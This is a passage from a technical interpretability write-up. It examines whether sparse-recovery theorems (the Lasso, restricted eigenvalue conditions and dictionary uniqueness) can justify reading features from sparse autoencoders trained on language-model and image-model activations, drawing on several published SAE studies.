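They also replace the union of two supports with the 2k features that the encoder ranks highest on one input, arguing that this picks out the supports that interact most. Their SAEs have 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions with k = 40, so S contains 80 features. A standard TopK SAE scored 0.183 on layer 12 of the language model Pythia-160M and 0.163 on DINOv2. Adding R to the training loss of a variant that allows negative feature values reduced that variant's score from 0.183 to 0.114 on Pythia and from 0.159 to 0.130 on DINOv2.

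Random directions have an expected score of 79/768, or 0.103, and Nelson and colleagues measured about 0.10 in SAEs trained on synthetic data with random directions. By this measure, the ordinary SAE for Pythia is nearly twice as far from an isometry as a random dictionary, and the penalised SAE is close to random.

But R is an average, and the definition concerns the worst eigenvalue. If two directions in S were identical, G would have eigenvalues 0 and 2 and the dictionary couldn't distinguish the two features, yet R would rise by only 0.025, so a score of 0.114 doesn't rule this out. A score of 0.183 does imply that some eigenvalue is at least 0.43 away from 1. The published scores therefore show that the dictionaries are well conditioned on average over these supports, but δ remains unknown.

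Even 80 random directions in 768 dimensions typically have eigenvalues from about 0.47 to 1.72, a distortion of 0.72, which slightly exceeds the 0.71 that the sharp theorem allows. In the running example, 256 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have eigenvalues from about 0.56 to 1.56, and the distortion of 0.56 is within the limit.

### Related features and the error cone

The restricted eigenvalue condition drops RIP's limit on stretching, but related features can still make κ small. If a₁ and a₂ have inner product ρ, κ² is at most 1 − ρ, because the error that moves activity from feature 1 to feature 2 lies in the cone. At ρ = 0.9, the Lasso error bound 3λ√k/κ² is at least ten times what it would be for an orthonormal dictionary with the same λ. At 0.989, the maximum for the AEN dictionary with 126 active features, it would be at least 90 times as large if the two directions point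 nearly the same way rather than nearly opposite ways.

With many active features, such a pair weakens the bound even when neither of its members is active. If an error of length 1 is spread evenly over 128 active features, its absolute values sum to 11.3. The cone then allows the absolute values on the inactive features to sum to 33.9, so we can put about +17 on one member of the pair and −17 on the other. These two entries make up most of the error's length, and κ² is again about 0.1. But the pair mainly weakens the bound on the inactive features. If we measure the error only on the active features, as Bickel and colleagues do in one version of the condition, an inactive pair makes little difference unless a₁ − a₂ points along the active directions.

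Antipodal pairs are less of a problem when feature values can't be negative. The Lasso proof then compares plain sums instead of sums of absolute values, and the error must satisfy Σδ_i ≤ ½‖δ‖₁. For an antipodal pair, the dangerous error raises both features by the same amount. If each rises by 1, Σδ_i is 2 and ½‖δ‖₁ is 1, so the proof excludes this error. Lowering both is possible only when both are active. For a nearly parallel pair, the dangerous error lowers one feature and raises the other, so its sum is zero and the inequality allows it. A dictionary with white and black shirts in opposite directions can therefore fail every coherence and RIP test and still be harmless for codes from a ReLU network, provided the two features are not active together.

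A cluster of feature directions can make κ zero even when no two of them are nearly parallel. Suppose the directions for the seven days of the week formed a regular heptagon in a plane. Neighbouring days would have an inner product of only 0.62, but Tuesday's direction would equal 0.80 times the sum of Monday's and Wednesday's. When only Tuesday is active, the error with 1 on Tuesday and −0.80 on each neighbour has a mass of 1.6 off the support, which is small enough to put it in the cone. Since A maps this error to zero, κ = 0.

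Without noise, basis pursuit would still recover Tuesday alone, because the alternative has a larger sum. But if Monday and Wednesday were both active at value 1, it would wrongly return Tuesday at 1.25, because 1.25 is less than their sum of 2. Requiring nonnegative values wouldn't prevent this error. Real day directions presumably have components outside the plane, which would make the dependence only approximate. The problem also changes if we count the whole circle as one two-dimensional feature.

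### Representation directions and probe directions

Large overlaps between feature directions don't necessarily stop a network from reading the features, as the earlier construction by Garg and colleagues showed. Its feature directions a_i = c_i + λa* all lean towards a*, and its probes b_i = c_i + λb* all lean towards b*. Multiplying out shows why the readings still work:

b_i · a_j = c_i · c_j + λ c_i · a* + λ b* · c_j + λ² b* · a*.

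If every inner product on the right is at most μ in absolute value, the interference is at most (1 + λ)²μ. For i = j, the first term is 1 and the reading is nearly correct. The shared component a* makes the feature directions look almost parallel, but the probes barely respond to it.

Garg and colleagues also show that if no probe or feature direction is longer than γ and every reading is accurate to within ε, the cosine between a feature's direction and its own probe is at least (1 − ε)/γ². With all lengths equal to 1 and very small errors, each probe must nearly coincide with its feature direction, and different features must be nearly perpendicular. The construction avoids this only by using long vectors. At λ = 3, probes and feature directions both have length √10, so the bound allows a cosine of about 0.1, which is the value in the construction.

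Probes with large norms magnify the remainder, and κ² is at most 0.1 when two feature directions have a cosine of 0.9. In both cases the features may still be readable, but the readings are sensitive to the remainder.

An SAE's decoder columns estimate the feature directions, and its encoder rows act as probes. Garg and colleagues point out that researchers have been unsure which of the two is a feature's "true" direction. A feature can have both, and they can differ, so the overlaps between decoder columns can't show whether each feature can be read with one fixed inner product. Checking that requires the products of encoder rows with decoder columns.

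### A check for a given layer

Start by removing dead features from the dictionary and scaling the remaining columns to unit length. Then collect the supports of a large sample of real inputs. The check has three parts:

1. For many pairs of inputs, compute the smallest eigenvalue of G on the union of their supports. In the running example this is a matrix of at most 256 by 256, so a million pairs are feasible. Compare the results with the 0.56 expected for random directions, and keep the minimum as well as the average.
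2. Repeat this with pairs chosen to be difficult. Two unrelated texts will rarely involve both members of a nearly parallel pair, so use texts on the same topic, or take one support and swap some of its features for their nearest neighbours.
3. Search for errors in the cone that A nearly sends to zero. For each active feature i, look for a combination Σc_j a_j of other directions that comes close to a_i and whose coefficients have absolute values summing to at most 3. This is a convex problem. The error with 1 on feature i and −c_j on the others lies in the cone for every support that contains i, so κ² is at most the squared distance between a_i and the combination, divided by 1 + Σc_j².

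The third part would detect the dependence among the days of the week, which comparing pairs would miss. For nonnegative codes, we should discard errors that violate the inequality above or lower an inactive feature.

The supports should come from individual inputs. Chaudhry and colleagues define their active set over a whole batch and report a median condition number above 10¹³ for one kind of SAE on Pythia 70M. The number could be this large either because the features active on one input are almost linearly dependent, or because more than 512 features were active somewhere in the batch, which makes G singular in a layer with 512 dimensions.

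A search for bad vectors can show that κ is small but not that it is large. The eigenvalues are exact for the unions tested, so they show that the sampled codes can be told apart in principle. They don't show that the Lasso would find those codes, and they don't cover inputs that combine features in new ways.

All of this concerns the dictionary we supply, and an SAE dictionary is an estimate shaped by its training objective. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet under the standard objective, squared error plus a penalty on the sum of nonnegative feature values. One condition limits the cosine between two feature directions. It allows them to be closely aligned if both features are sometimes off at the same time, but rules out a cosine near 1 if they never are. Roughly, closely aligned directions in the second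 case would explain similar data, and merging them would improve the objective.

It also follows that an optimal dictionary has no feature that is active only when another feature is. Suppose the network has one direction for base64 text and another for ASCII characters in base64. The second feature occurs only with the first, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both, and it splits the general feature into separate specific ones instead. An overlap between the network's two directions would then never appear in the measurements. Dorrell also shows that as the dictionary grows very wide, the objective favours splitting the data until each direction in it has its own feature. We should therefore expect feature directions to lie closer to their nearest neighbours in larger dictionaries, even if the network stays the same.

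Retraining gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in the feature directions. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the same Pythia-160M activations with different random seeds, and the average cosine between matched directions was 0.81, an angle of about 36 degrees. Because the directions differ this much, it makes sense to run the check on several independently trained dictionaries and to distrust any result that appears in only one.

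## Checking sparsity, co-occurrence and the unexplained remainder

Even if a dictionary A passes every test of its directions, a recovery theorem also needs suitable codes z and remainders w.

### What the theorems assume

The Lasso bound holds for a fixed dictionary and doesn't depend on why particular features are active together. The typical-case theorems for inner products do depend on this, because they rely on the interference from different features mostly cancelling out.

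| Assumption about | Lasso, fixed dictionary | Inner products, typical inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of active features | At most k, or only a small tail beyond the k largest | At most k |
| Which features occur together | Any combination for which the cone condition holds | A random combination, or one that doesn't depend on the directions |
| Feature values | Any size, unless the support must be exact | Between −1 and 1, with a minimum size if the support must be exact |
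| Remainder | Correlation with every direction at most λ/2 | Independent of the code and the dictionary, with independent light-tailed entries |

The last column uses Vompa's condition for finding the support, which holds when the smallest active value minus the largest error on an active feature exceeds the largest error on an inactive feature.

### The number of active features

In compressed sensing, k is an unknown but fixed property of the data, but in interpretability it is usually a design choice, as Chaudhry and colleagues point out. A TopK SAE keeps at most k latents active even on random vectors, so its sparse codes aren't evidence that a layer is sparse.

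Reconstruction error can't be used to find the right k either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built activation vectors from 50 perpendicular directions in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An SAE limited to an average of 5 active features reached a squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 from the true directions under the same limit, because the SAE could blend features that occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the k that minimizes the average overlap between learned directions. This method found the right value in the toy model, and on Gemma 2 2B it gave the value at which probes on a few SAE features worked best. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active features.

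A toy model has a definite number of active features, but a real layer may not. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) justifies its sparsity assumption by citing the small residuals of SAEs with 8,192 directions. For Gemma 3 1B on the COCO dataset, the residual is 0.277 with k = 32 active features, 0.234 with 64 and 0.201 with 128. For the large DINOv2 image model, it falls from 0.395 to 0.322 over the same range. If 32 features were enough to describe these activations, the residual should have levelled off beyond k = 32.

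The theorems also require every input to have at most k active features, but many SAEs control only the average number. An average of 128 still allows up to half the inputs to have 256 or more active features. For such an SAE, setting k to a high percentile of the measured counts is safer, and inputs with counts above k should be treated as outside the theorems' guarantees.

### Features active on many inputs

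If supports were uniformly random in the running example (d = 4,096, m = 131,072, k = 128), each feature would be active on one input in 1,024. But real SAEs contain dense features, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines as features active on more than 10 percent of tokens. These are active at least a hundred times as often as the random model predicts.

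Dense features could be an artifact of SAE training. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained a new SAE on layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B after removing the subspace spanned by the dense features. It learned far fewer dense features than an SAE trained after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of other features. This suggests that the dense signal is present in the layer's activations.

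Some of these features appear to track the position in a sentence or paragraph, mark nouns, verbs and other content words, or promote next tokens that start with a particular letter. One pair is strongly correlated with the entropy of the model's output, and ablating a feature from that pair changes the entropy. Sun and colleagues have explained fewer than half of the dense features, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

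In one SAE at layer 25, 21 letter features make up 20 percent of the dense features, so there are about 105 dense features in total. Each dense feature is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so an average token has more than ten of them active. That is a small share of the limit if a theorem allows k = 128 active features, but about a third of it if the theorem allows only 29.

We could instead treat the dense features as a separate part Uy and remove its subspace before decoding, as discussed earlier. This requires only the subspace, so it works even if the SAE's dense features don't match the individual quantities the network stores. We would need different subspaces at different depths, though, because Sun and colleagues found that the dense subspace changes between the early, middle and final layers.

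Dense features also affect the assumption that codes are nonnegative. Most features active on more than 30 percent of tokens come in nearly antipodal pairs, which is how a nonnegative code represents a quantity that can be positive or negative. Splitting signed features this way keeps the advantages of nonnegative codes as long as the two halves are never active together, but it adds a column for every signed feature.

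### Features that occur together

Suppose 20 active features of value 1 belong to one topic, and each has an inner product of 0.1 with the direction of an inactive feature from the same topic. Together they add 2 to the inactive feature's reading, so it looks twice as strong as an active feature. With random directions, interference from all 128 active features has a standard deviation of only about 0.18. Small overlaps that are harmless under the assumptions of a typical-case theorem can therefore cause large errors if the features that overlap with the same direction tend to be active together.

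The Lasso handles this case better. If the 20 active directions also have inner products of 0.1 with each other, regressing the inactive direction on them gives coefficients that sum to 0.69. That sum is below the irrepresentable condition's limit of 1, so these overlaps would not make the noiseless Lasso activate the absent feature.

We can measure how much co-occurrence matters in a layer by computing the interference on real codes, then shuffling each feature's values across inputs and computing it again. Shuffling keeps the frequency and size of every feature but destroys co-occurrence. If the largest errors shrink a lot, a theorem that assumes random supports is too optimistic for this layer.

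### How quickly feature values decay

We can relax exact sparsity. Let τ be the sum of the absolute values outside the k largest entries of z. Repeating the Lasso derivation with this tail gives

‖δ_off‖₁ ≤ 3‖δ_S‖₁ + 4τ,

where δ is the error and S now holds the k largest entries. There are two cases. If 4τ is at most ‖δ_S‖₁, the error lies in a cone with factor 4, and its length is at most 4λ√k/κ² for the κ of that cone. Otherwise, the absolute values of the error sum to less than 20τ. Approximate sparsity therefore costs a slightly stronger condition on the dictionary, a larger constant and an error that grows with the tail.

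A quickly shrinking tail helps with the total error but makes the support harder to find. Suppose the largest value is 1 and each later value is 0.9 times the one before. The 16 largest hold 97 percent of the code's squared length, but τ is 1.85, so the bound 20τ is 37, far more than the sum of all the values, which is 10. Taking k = 50 lowers 20τ to about 1 but makes the first bound larger. If each reading can be wrong by 0.1, however, a threshold can reliably separate only values above 0.2 from zero. These are again the first 16, so the smaller values are better treated as unrecovered than as absent.

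In Vompa's experiments, feature values decay steeply in the language model Qwen3-4B and more gently in the image model CLIP. The measured decay depends partly on the decoder, since matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time, tends to produce steeply decaying codes. To test support recovery, Vompa generated synthetic codes with a minimum active value of 0.1, which real codes aren't guaranteed to have.

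### How much SAEs leave unexplained

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fail to reconstruct in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For SAEs with about 60 active features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the fit 0.186 + 2.708 m^(−0.317) for the unexplained share of variance, where m is the dictionary size. The table compares this fit with other published figures.

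| Model | SAE | Unexplained variance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | Three dictionary sizes | At most 35% | Shi and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | m = 131,072, about 60 active | About 25%, from the fit | Engels and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Unlimited m, about 60 active | 18.6%, extrapolated | Engels and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-Base, layer 5 | TopK, 32 active | 30% | Vompa |
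| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | TopK, 32 active | 0.1% | Vompa |

For the running example, the Lasso bound with Gaussian noise was about 5.2‖w‖/κ². Even when κ = 1, this is smaller than the length of h only if w accounts for less than about 4 percent of the squared length of h. Most of the SAEs in the table leave a much larger share unexplained.

The figure for Qwen looks much better but is hard to interpret. Replacing the activations with the SAE's output still raised the model's loss by 0.10 from a baseline of 1.98. A matching-pursuit SAE explained 0.01 percentage points more variance but raised the loss by only 0.04. A few extreme values probably dominate the variance, so an error that is tiny compared with h may still be large compared with ordinary features.

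The remainder is also far from random. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation vector to the SAE's error and tested it on new tokens. The map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance, averaged over the coordinates. They show that this isn't mainly because SAEs shrink feature values. Some predictability is automatic, since the activation vector contains the error. If independent noise made up a quarter of the variance in every direction, the same regression would explain a quarter of the noise's variance. Scores well above the share of activation variance that the SAE leaves unexplained suggest that it misses whole subspaces.

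The size of the error is stronger evidence against independent noise. A linear function of h explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length, whereas it would explain almost none for independent Gaussian noise. Larger SAEs also tended to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

A dense component would explain part of the remainder. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a single cue plus a residual spread evenly over many perpendicular directions. A TopK code keeps the cue if the cue is large enough, but the share of the residual it captures approaches zero as the number of directions grows. With 4,096 Gaussian coordinates, the 128 largest hold only about 20 percent of the squared length. The sparse part can therefore be recovered accurately even when the remainder is large. A larger dictionary may not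 remove the remainder. In a control that Shi and colleagues describe, the error on Gaussian data fell with dictionary size at an exponent of only −0.04, compared with −0.26 on GPT-2 small.

Part of the SAE's error comes from its encoder and doesn't belong in the remainder w. Running 32 steps of matching pursuit reduced the unexplained variance in CLIP from 30 to 24 percent. To estimate w for a theorem, we should therefore use the best sparse code we can find for the dictionary.

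### Choosing λ for a structured remainder

The Lasso proof requires λ to be at least twice the largest correlation between w and any feature direction. For Gaussian noise in the running example, this minimum is about 0.15‖w‖.

Suppose w is a single feature, "December", that the dictionary lacks, and that its direction has inner product 0.44 with the direction for "Christmas". In Chaudhry and colleagues' TopK SAE with 128 active features, a tenth of the directions overlap at least this much with another. Activating "Christmas" would explain part of w and reduce the squared error. With a small λ, this reduction outweighs the L1 penalty, so the Lasso activates "Christmas" even though that feature is absent.

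Raising λ to 0.88‖w‖ satisfies the proof's condition again, but the error bound grows in proportion, from 5.2‖w‖/κ² to about 30‖w‖/κ². A larger λ also shrinks the estimates. When the active directions are perpendicular, the Lasso subtracts λ from the size of each reading and returns zero for anything smaller. If w holds a quarter of the squared length of h and the 128 active features are equally strong, each has a value of about 0.077‖h‖. The safe λ for Gaussian noise is 0.076‖h‖, which removes almost all of the signal. For the missing "December" it is 0.44‖h‖, and the Lasso sets all 128 features to zero. A smaller λ may work well in practice, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

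Several changes reduce the cost:

- **Use a different λ for each input.** The bound applies to one input at a time, and Engels and colleagues' results suggest that we can predict which inputs have large remainders. This still requires a bound on the remainder's correlation with the feature directions.
- **Refit the values.** After the Lasso has chosen the features, ordinary least squares on those features removes the shrinkage. It can't restore features that the Lasso missed, and it may give false ones more weight.
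- **Penalise features unequally.** The adaptive Lasso puts a smaller penalty on features that an initial estimate finds to be large. Chaudhry and colleagues replace this estimate with a running average over training batches, which is cheap but penalises rare features heavily even on inputs where they are strong.
- **Add a squared penalty.** The elastic net makes the code more stable when active directions are similar, but shrinks the values further and tends to activate similar features together.

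Chaudhry and colleagues motivate their method by stating that dictionaries for language models necessarily violate the irrepresentable condition. This claim is too strong, because whether the condition holds depends on which features are active. When only one feature is active, the condition holds as long as no other feature's direction is parallel or opposite to that feature's direction.

### Animals and attributes

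The checks so far assume that the values the network reads are the coefficients in one sum, h = Az + w. Interpretability researchers have debated a counterexample in which this assumption fails even though every feature has a direction and a linear readout. In it, a language model stores features for 1,000 animals, only a few of them active at a time, in a 50-dimensional subspace. Fifty attribute directions, such as size and furriness, span the same subspace. Some circuits read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, for example to work out that a furry animal may bother people with allergies.

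Let the attribute directions u₁, …, u₅₀ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let e be the unit vector for "elephant". If only the elephant is active, h = e. A probe along e reads 1, while a probe along u_j reads u_j · e, which is typically about 0.14 in absolute value because the 50 squared readings sum to 1. Either set of values rebuilds h:

h = 1 · e and h = Σ_j (u_j · e) u_j.

A dictionary containing all 1,050 directions can't use both sets as its coefficients, because the sum would be 2h. Halving all the values brings the sum back to h, but then every coefficient is half the value the circuits read.

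Basis pursuit still succeeds by the theorem's definition. If no two directions are parallel or opposite, it recovers every code with one active feature, so it returns 1 for "elephant" and 0 for every attribute. But the allergy circuit reads a nonzero value for furriness. The network uses that value as information about elephants, although it counts as interference from "elephant" under the theorem.

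Some critics replied that the attributes are then the real features, and that "elephant" is only a name for a common combination. Such a layer could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with identical attributes unless it had a separate label direction for each animal, and an ordinary dictionary could then contain both the labels and the attributes. Defenders answered that the layer can still represent a tiny elephant by adding "tiny" to "elephant", with interference of about 0.14. Using only attributes would also give each elephant circuit 50 connections, while using only animals would give the allergy circuit up to 1,000.

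Another objection was that later training could leave the model with no common "elephant" feature. If the model learned a new attribute, such as an animal's Scrabble score, new circuits might read a combination that includes it while old circuits kept reading the old combination. The reply was that ordinary feature directions can also drift, and a good tool should then show two related features. A third suggestion was to choose the shortest description for each input, such as "bunny" plus 0.2 of "cute" for an unusually cute bunny. But a probe for "cute" would read 0.2 plus the cuteness already contained in "bunny", so the code still wouldn't match what the circuit reads.

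The discussion also produced a version with labels, in which each animal direction has one part in the attribute subspace and a label in 50 further dimensions. A model with a dense part can recover both the attribute and animal values in this version. We take the 50 attribute readings as the dense part, remove their subspace, and recover the animals from what is left. In the original version, removing the attributes leaves nothing from which to recover the animals. Even with labels, a circuit that reads along the full elephant direction depends on the label and all 50 attributes, so its connections remain hard to interpret.

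The example is hypothetical, and we don't know how often real layers work this way. But if we know which direction a later neuron reads, we can compute that direction's inner product with h and compare it with the value in the sparse code. If the two differ greatly on inputs where the remainder is small, the code reconstructs h accurately but doesn't contain the value the neuron receives.

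## When the directions must be learned from activations

The restricted eigenvalue condition takes the dictionary A as given, so a good value of κ doesn't show that a proposed dictionary is the right one. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, are always active together, and take values between 1 and 2. If we rotate both directions by 20 degrees in their plane, every activation vector is still a sum of the two new directions with positive coefficients. Both dictionaries have κ = 1, fit the data exactly and use two active features, but only one contains the directions that produced the data.

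Dictionary learning is the problem of finding A and the codes together. Some ambiguity always remains, because we can renumber the features, or double the length of a direction and halve its values. The theory therefore gives conditions for a dictionary to be unique up to order and scale. The dictionary in the example isn't unique even in this sense, because the two features always occur together.

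### Conditions for a unique dictionary

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that different k-sparse codes always give different activation vectors. This is the sparse eigenvalue condition of order 2k, so a bound on κ for all supports of size k satisfies the uniqueness theorem's assumption about A. The theorem's other assumptions are about the data.

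The proof works by counting supports. All activation vectors with support S lie in the k-dimensional space spanned by the directions in S. A rival dictionary B of the same size might use different supports for different inputs, but there are only (m choose k) possible supports. If k times that many inputs have support S, at least k of them must share a support in B. If the feature values on these inputs vary enough, that support in B spans the same space as S does in A. A combinatorial lemma then matches the individual columns of B to those of A. Roughly, the spaces for two supports that share only feature i intersect in the line along a_i.

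According to Hillar and Sommer, an earlier theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein requires k + 1 inputs for every possible support and also restricts the alternative dictionary and its codes. Hillar and Sommer remove those restrictions, but their explicit construction uses k(m choose k)² inputs. If the active values are random, (k + 1)(m choose k) inputs are enough with probability one.

None of these sample sizes is attainable. In the running example (d = 4,096, m = 131,072, k = 128), there are about e¹⁰¹⁰ possible supports, while the SAE's training corpus has about 90 million vectors, or e¹⁸. The theorems show only that these sample sizes are sufficient, so learning may need far fewer inputs. But they can't guarantee that a dictionary learned from real data is correct.

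*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) allows for noise. If B and some k-sparse codes fit every activation vector to within a small enough ε, each direction in A has a counterpart in B, up to an error proportional to ε. The result also doesn't require every support to occur. It requires only that every feature belongs to the same number r of supports, and that no other feature belongs to all the supports containing a given feature. For example, if we place the features on a circle, the m runs of k neighbours are enough.

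A then has to map different codes to different activations only for the supports that occur. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with five perpendicular unit vectors and a sixth direction equal to the sum of the first, third and fifth. With two active features, codes aren't unique in general, because directions 1 and 3 add up to direction 6 minus direction 5. But if the six directions are arranged in a circle and only neighbouring pairs occur, the data still determine the dictionary. We found that limiting the supports relaxes the restricted eigenvalue condition in the same way. The guarantee still requires an unattainable number of inputs, more than (k − 1)(m choose k) for each support.

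In practice the learned dictionary will probably have the wrong size. With enough data, a dictionary that is too small can't fit to within ε. One with s surplus columns must contain at least m − (r − 1)s of the true directions. With runs of neighbours in the running example, r is 128, so this lower bound falls to zero at about 1,032 surplus columns, less than 1 percent of the dictionary.

### The atomic-features theorems

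Peng and colleagues also cover learned dictionaries of the wrong size. Under their lower RIP postulate, the true dictionary has M features, of which at most K are active. They compare it with a learned dictionary that has m directions, of which at most k are active, and that must also satisfy the lower RIP.

The uniqueness theorem assumes that the codes are rich, meaning that for every set of K features, the codes supported on that set don't fit into finitely many subspaces of dimension less than K. When K is at least 2, no finite collection of inputs is rich, because each code lies on a single line. Richness is therefore an assumption about all the inputs the network could conceivably receive, and it requires every combination of K features to occur, even implausible ones.

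If richness holds, Theorem 1 has three consequences for a learned dictionary that fits exactly. If the dictionary has the true size and sparsity, it is the true dictionary up to order. Its limit on active features can't be lower than K. If it has fewer than M directions, it must use at least 2K active features on some input. Peng and colleagues compare this to building a vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent one word for both, but would then need two words, "sidewalk-tree" and "no sidewalk", to describe a tree on its own.

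If the running example's dictionary were the true one, removing a single direction would double the required number of active features from 128 to 256. For larger reductions, a companion theorem gives a stronger bound that holds for almost every choice of directions. It shows that a dictionary with M′ directions needs at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M active features on some input. A dictionary 10 percent smaller would therefore need at least 411 active features on some input.

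The proof for smaller dictionaries links each true direction to the learned directions that represent it, which forms a graph. Any 2K true directions are linearly independent, so they link to at least 2K learned ones. Any K true directions lie in the span of one learned support, so they link to at most k learned ones. If k is below 2K, a lemma about graphs with these properties shows that each true direction can be matched to a different learned one, so m can't be smaller than M.

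Real SAEs are probably too small and fit only approximately. Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, addresses this case. Let p_i be the fraction of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions over all features outside the m most frequent. The theorem assumes that exactly K features are active on each input, that their values have a joint density bounded above and below, and that whenever feature i is active, any other given feature is absent with probability at least ρ. If

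p_i ≥ C · T(m),

then a learned dictionary with m directions and sparsity K contains a direction close to a_i, provided its squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible. A threshold on the corresponding learned feature also detects feature i accurately. The constant C doesn't depend on m or M.

The m most frequent true directions are always available as a dictionary. Their squared error is at most K · T(m), so the learned dictionary's error is of that order or less. When p_i is much larger than K · T(m), the learned dictionary must fit most of the supports containing feature i well. For each of those supports, some learned support spans nearly the same space, and intersecting these spaces isolates a_i.

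If the r-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to r^(−α), with α above 1, the number of features the guarantee covers grows as m^(1 − 1/α), where m is the dictionary size. With α = 2, making the dictionary 32 times as large increases that number by a factor of only 5.7.

The constant C is a bigger problem, because substituting K = 128 into the proof makes it larger than 10⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰, however well conditioned the dictionaries are. Since p_i is at most 1, the theorem guarantees nothing at this size unless the tail is practically zero. Peng and colleagues describe their bound as weak and report that SAEs in simulations recover a much larger share of the features than it guarantees. The theorem helps explain why small dictionaries might find the frequent features first, but it doesn't predict how many they will find.

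### What persists when the SAE changes

Under the recovery principle, SAEs of different sizes should share many directions. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 directions. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and allowed each direction only one match per comparison. A direction persists if it has a match in every larger SAE.

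| SAE size | Larger SAEs to match | Persistent directions (Gemini / Nemotron) | The same, with k = 128 in the smaller SAE | Matched after retraining with a new seed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59% / 51% | 43% / 41% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 73% / 69% | 59% / 64% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48% / 39% | 39% / 42% | 54% |

About 70 percent of the directions in the 4,096-direction SAEs persist, and a smaller share does in the 32,768-direction SAEs. The drop seems to come largely from training variation, because retraining an SAE of the larger size with a new seed reproduces only 54 percent of its directions. Frequent features persist more often, as the theory suggests. In the SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 directions, a randomly chosen persistent feature is more frequent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80 to 92 percent of the time.

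Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 directions on five different mixtures of their datasets. Any two of these SAEs for the same model shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. For principal components, the perpendicular directions that capture the most variance, the overlap was at most 15 percent and typically about 1 percent. Some of the mixtures, such as the one built from Wikipedia and the one without it, have no dataset in common, so the overlap between SAEs doesn't depend on training on the same texts.

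Chance can't explain these matches. Among 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest one to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.07 with it. Something in the embeddings or in the training method repeatedly leads SAEs to similar directions.

It is less clear that atomic features explain this stability. Texts about jazz form a cluster in any large corpus, and an SAE might learn a direction for that cluster whether or not the embedding model uses a jazz feature to build its vectors. Principal components are a weak comparison because they must be perpendicular and depend on the covariance of the whole dataset. Training SAEs on artificial vectors with the same clusters but no underlying sparse code would be a better control. Systematic errors are also stable. If a training objective always merges two features, every SAE trained on it will contain the merged direction.

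The experiment also can't refute Theorem 2. With a constant as large as the one in the proof, the theorem guarantees zero shared directions, which is compatible with any percentage. The results do support the general idea of a shared set of frequent features, at least for models that turn a text into one vector. Instability doesn't refute it, since an SAE that is too small isn't guaranteed to find the rare features. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test.

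A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose standard for a dictionary used in a recovery theorem. If every learned direction had a cosine of c with the true one, and the errors in different directions were unrelated, the dictionary would leave about 1 − c² of the squared length of h unexplained, or 51 percent at c = 0.7. The Lasso bound in the running example is informative only when the unexplained share is below 4 percent, which requires cosines of about 0.98.

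### Training can miss a unique dictionary

Even when only one dictionary fits, an SAE may not find it. In *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the optimum in closed form for an SAE without biases whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. As the probability that each feature is active approaches zero, the best encoder consists of the true feature directions. If the SAE has exactly as many features as there are true ones, this solution is unique except for the order of the features.

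In that limit, nearly every nonzero activation vector contains a single feature, whereas vectors in the running example contain up to 128. Even when a vector contains only one feature, the ReLU encoder returns the right code only if no two feature directions have a positive inner product. At most 2d directions can meet this condition, or 8,192 at a width of d = 4,096. An encoder that keeps only the largest reading avoids this restriction.

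Cui and colleagues argue from a counterexample that extreme sparsity is also necessary. Their dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). When features 1 and 2 are both active at value 1, an encoder that keeps only one feature misses the other. A plain ReLU would recover both, so the example shows that a particular encoder can fail, not that extreme sparsity is necessary. If features 2 and 3 are active together, they cancel and every decoder fails.

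*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) studies the same very sparse regime by adding up the errors an SAE makes on each feature alone. This loss is zero whenever the SAE reproduces every feature direction. An SAE with more learned features than true ones can do this in many ways, including some in which none of its learned features is a true one.

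Training can also stall at a positive loss. In Tang and colleagues' example, two perpendicular features share one learned feature, which reconstructs both as (½, ½), while a second learned feature is dead. The total squared error is 1, and changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce it. We can gradually turn the shared feature into a feature for the first direction alone while the error stays at 1. The error in this example therefore stays high because the second learned feature never becomes active, not because the first is a mixture. Researchers often restart dead features from new directions, and Tang and colleagues found that this lowered the final loss on Llama 3.1 8B for an SAE with the width and dictionary size of the running example.

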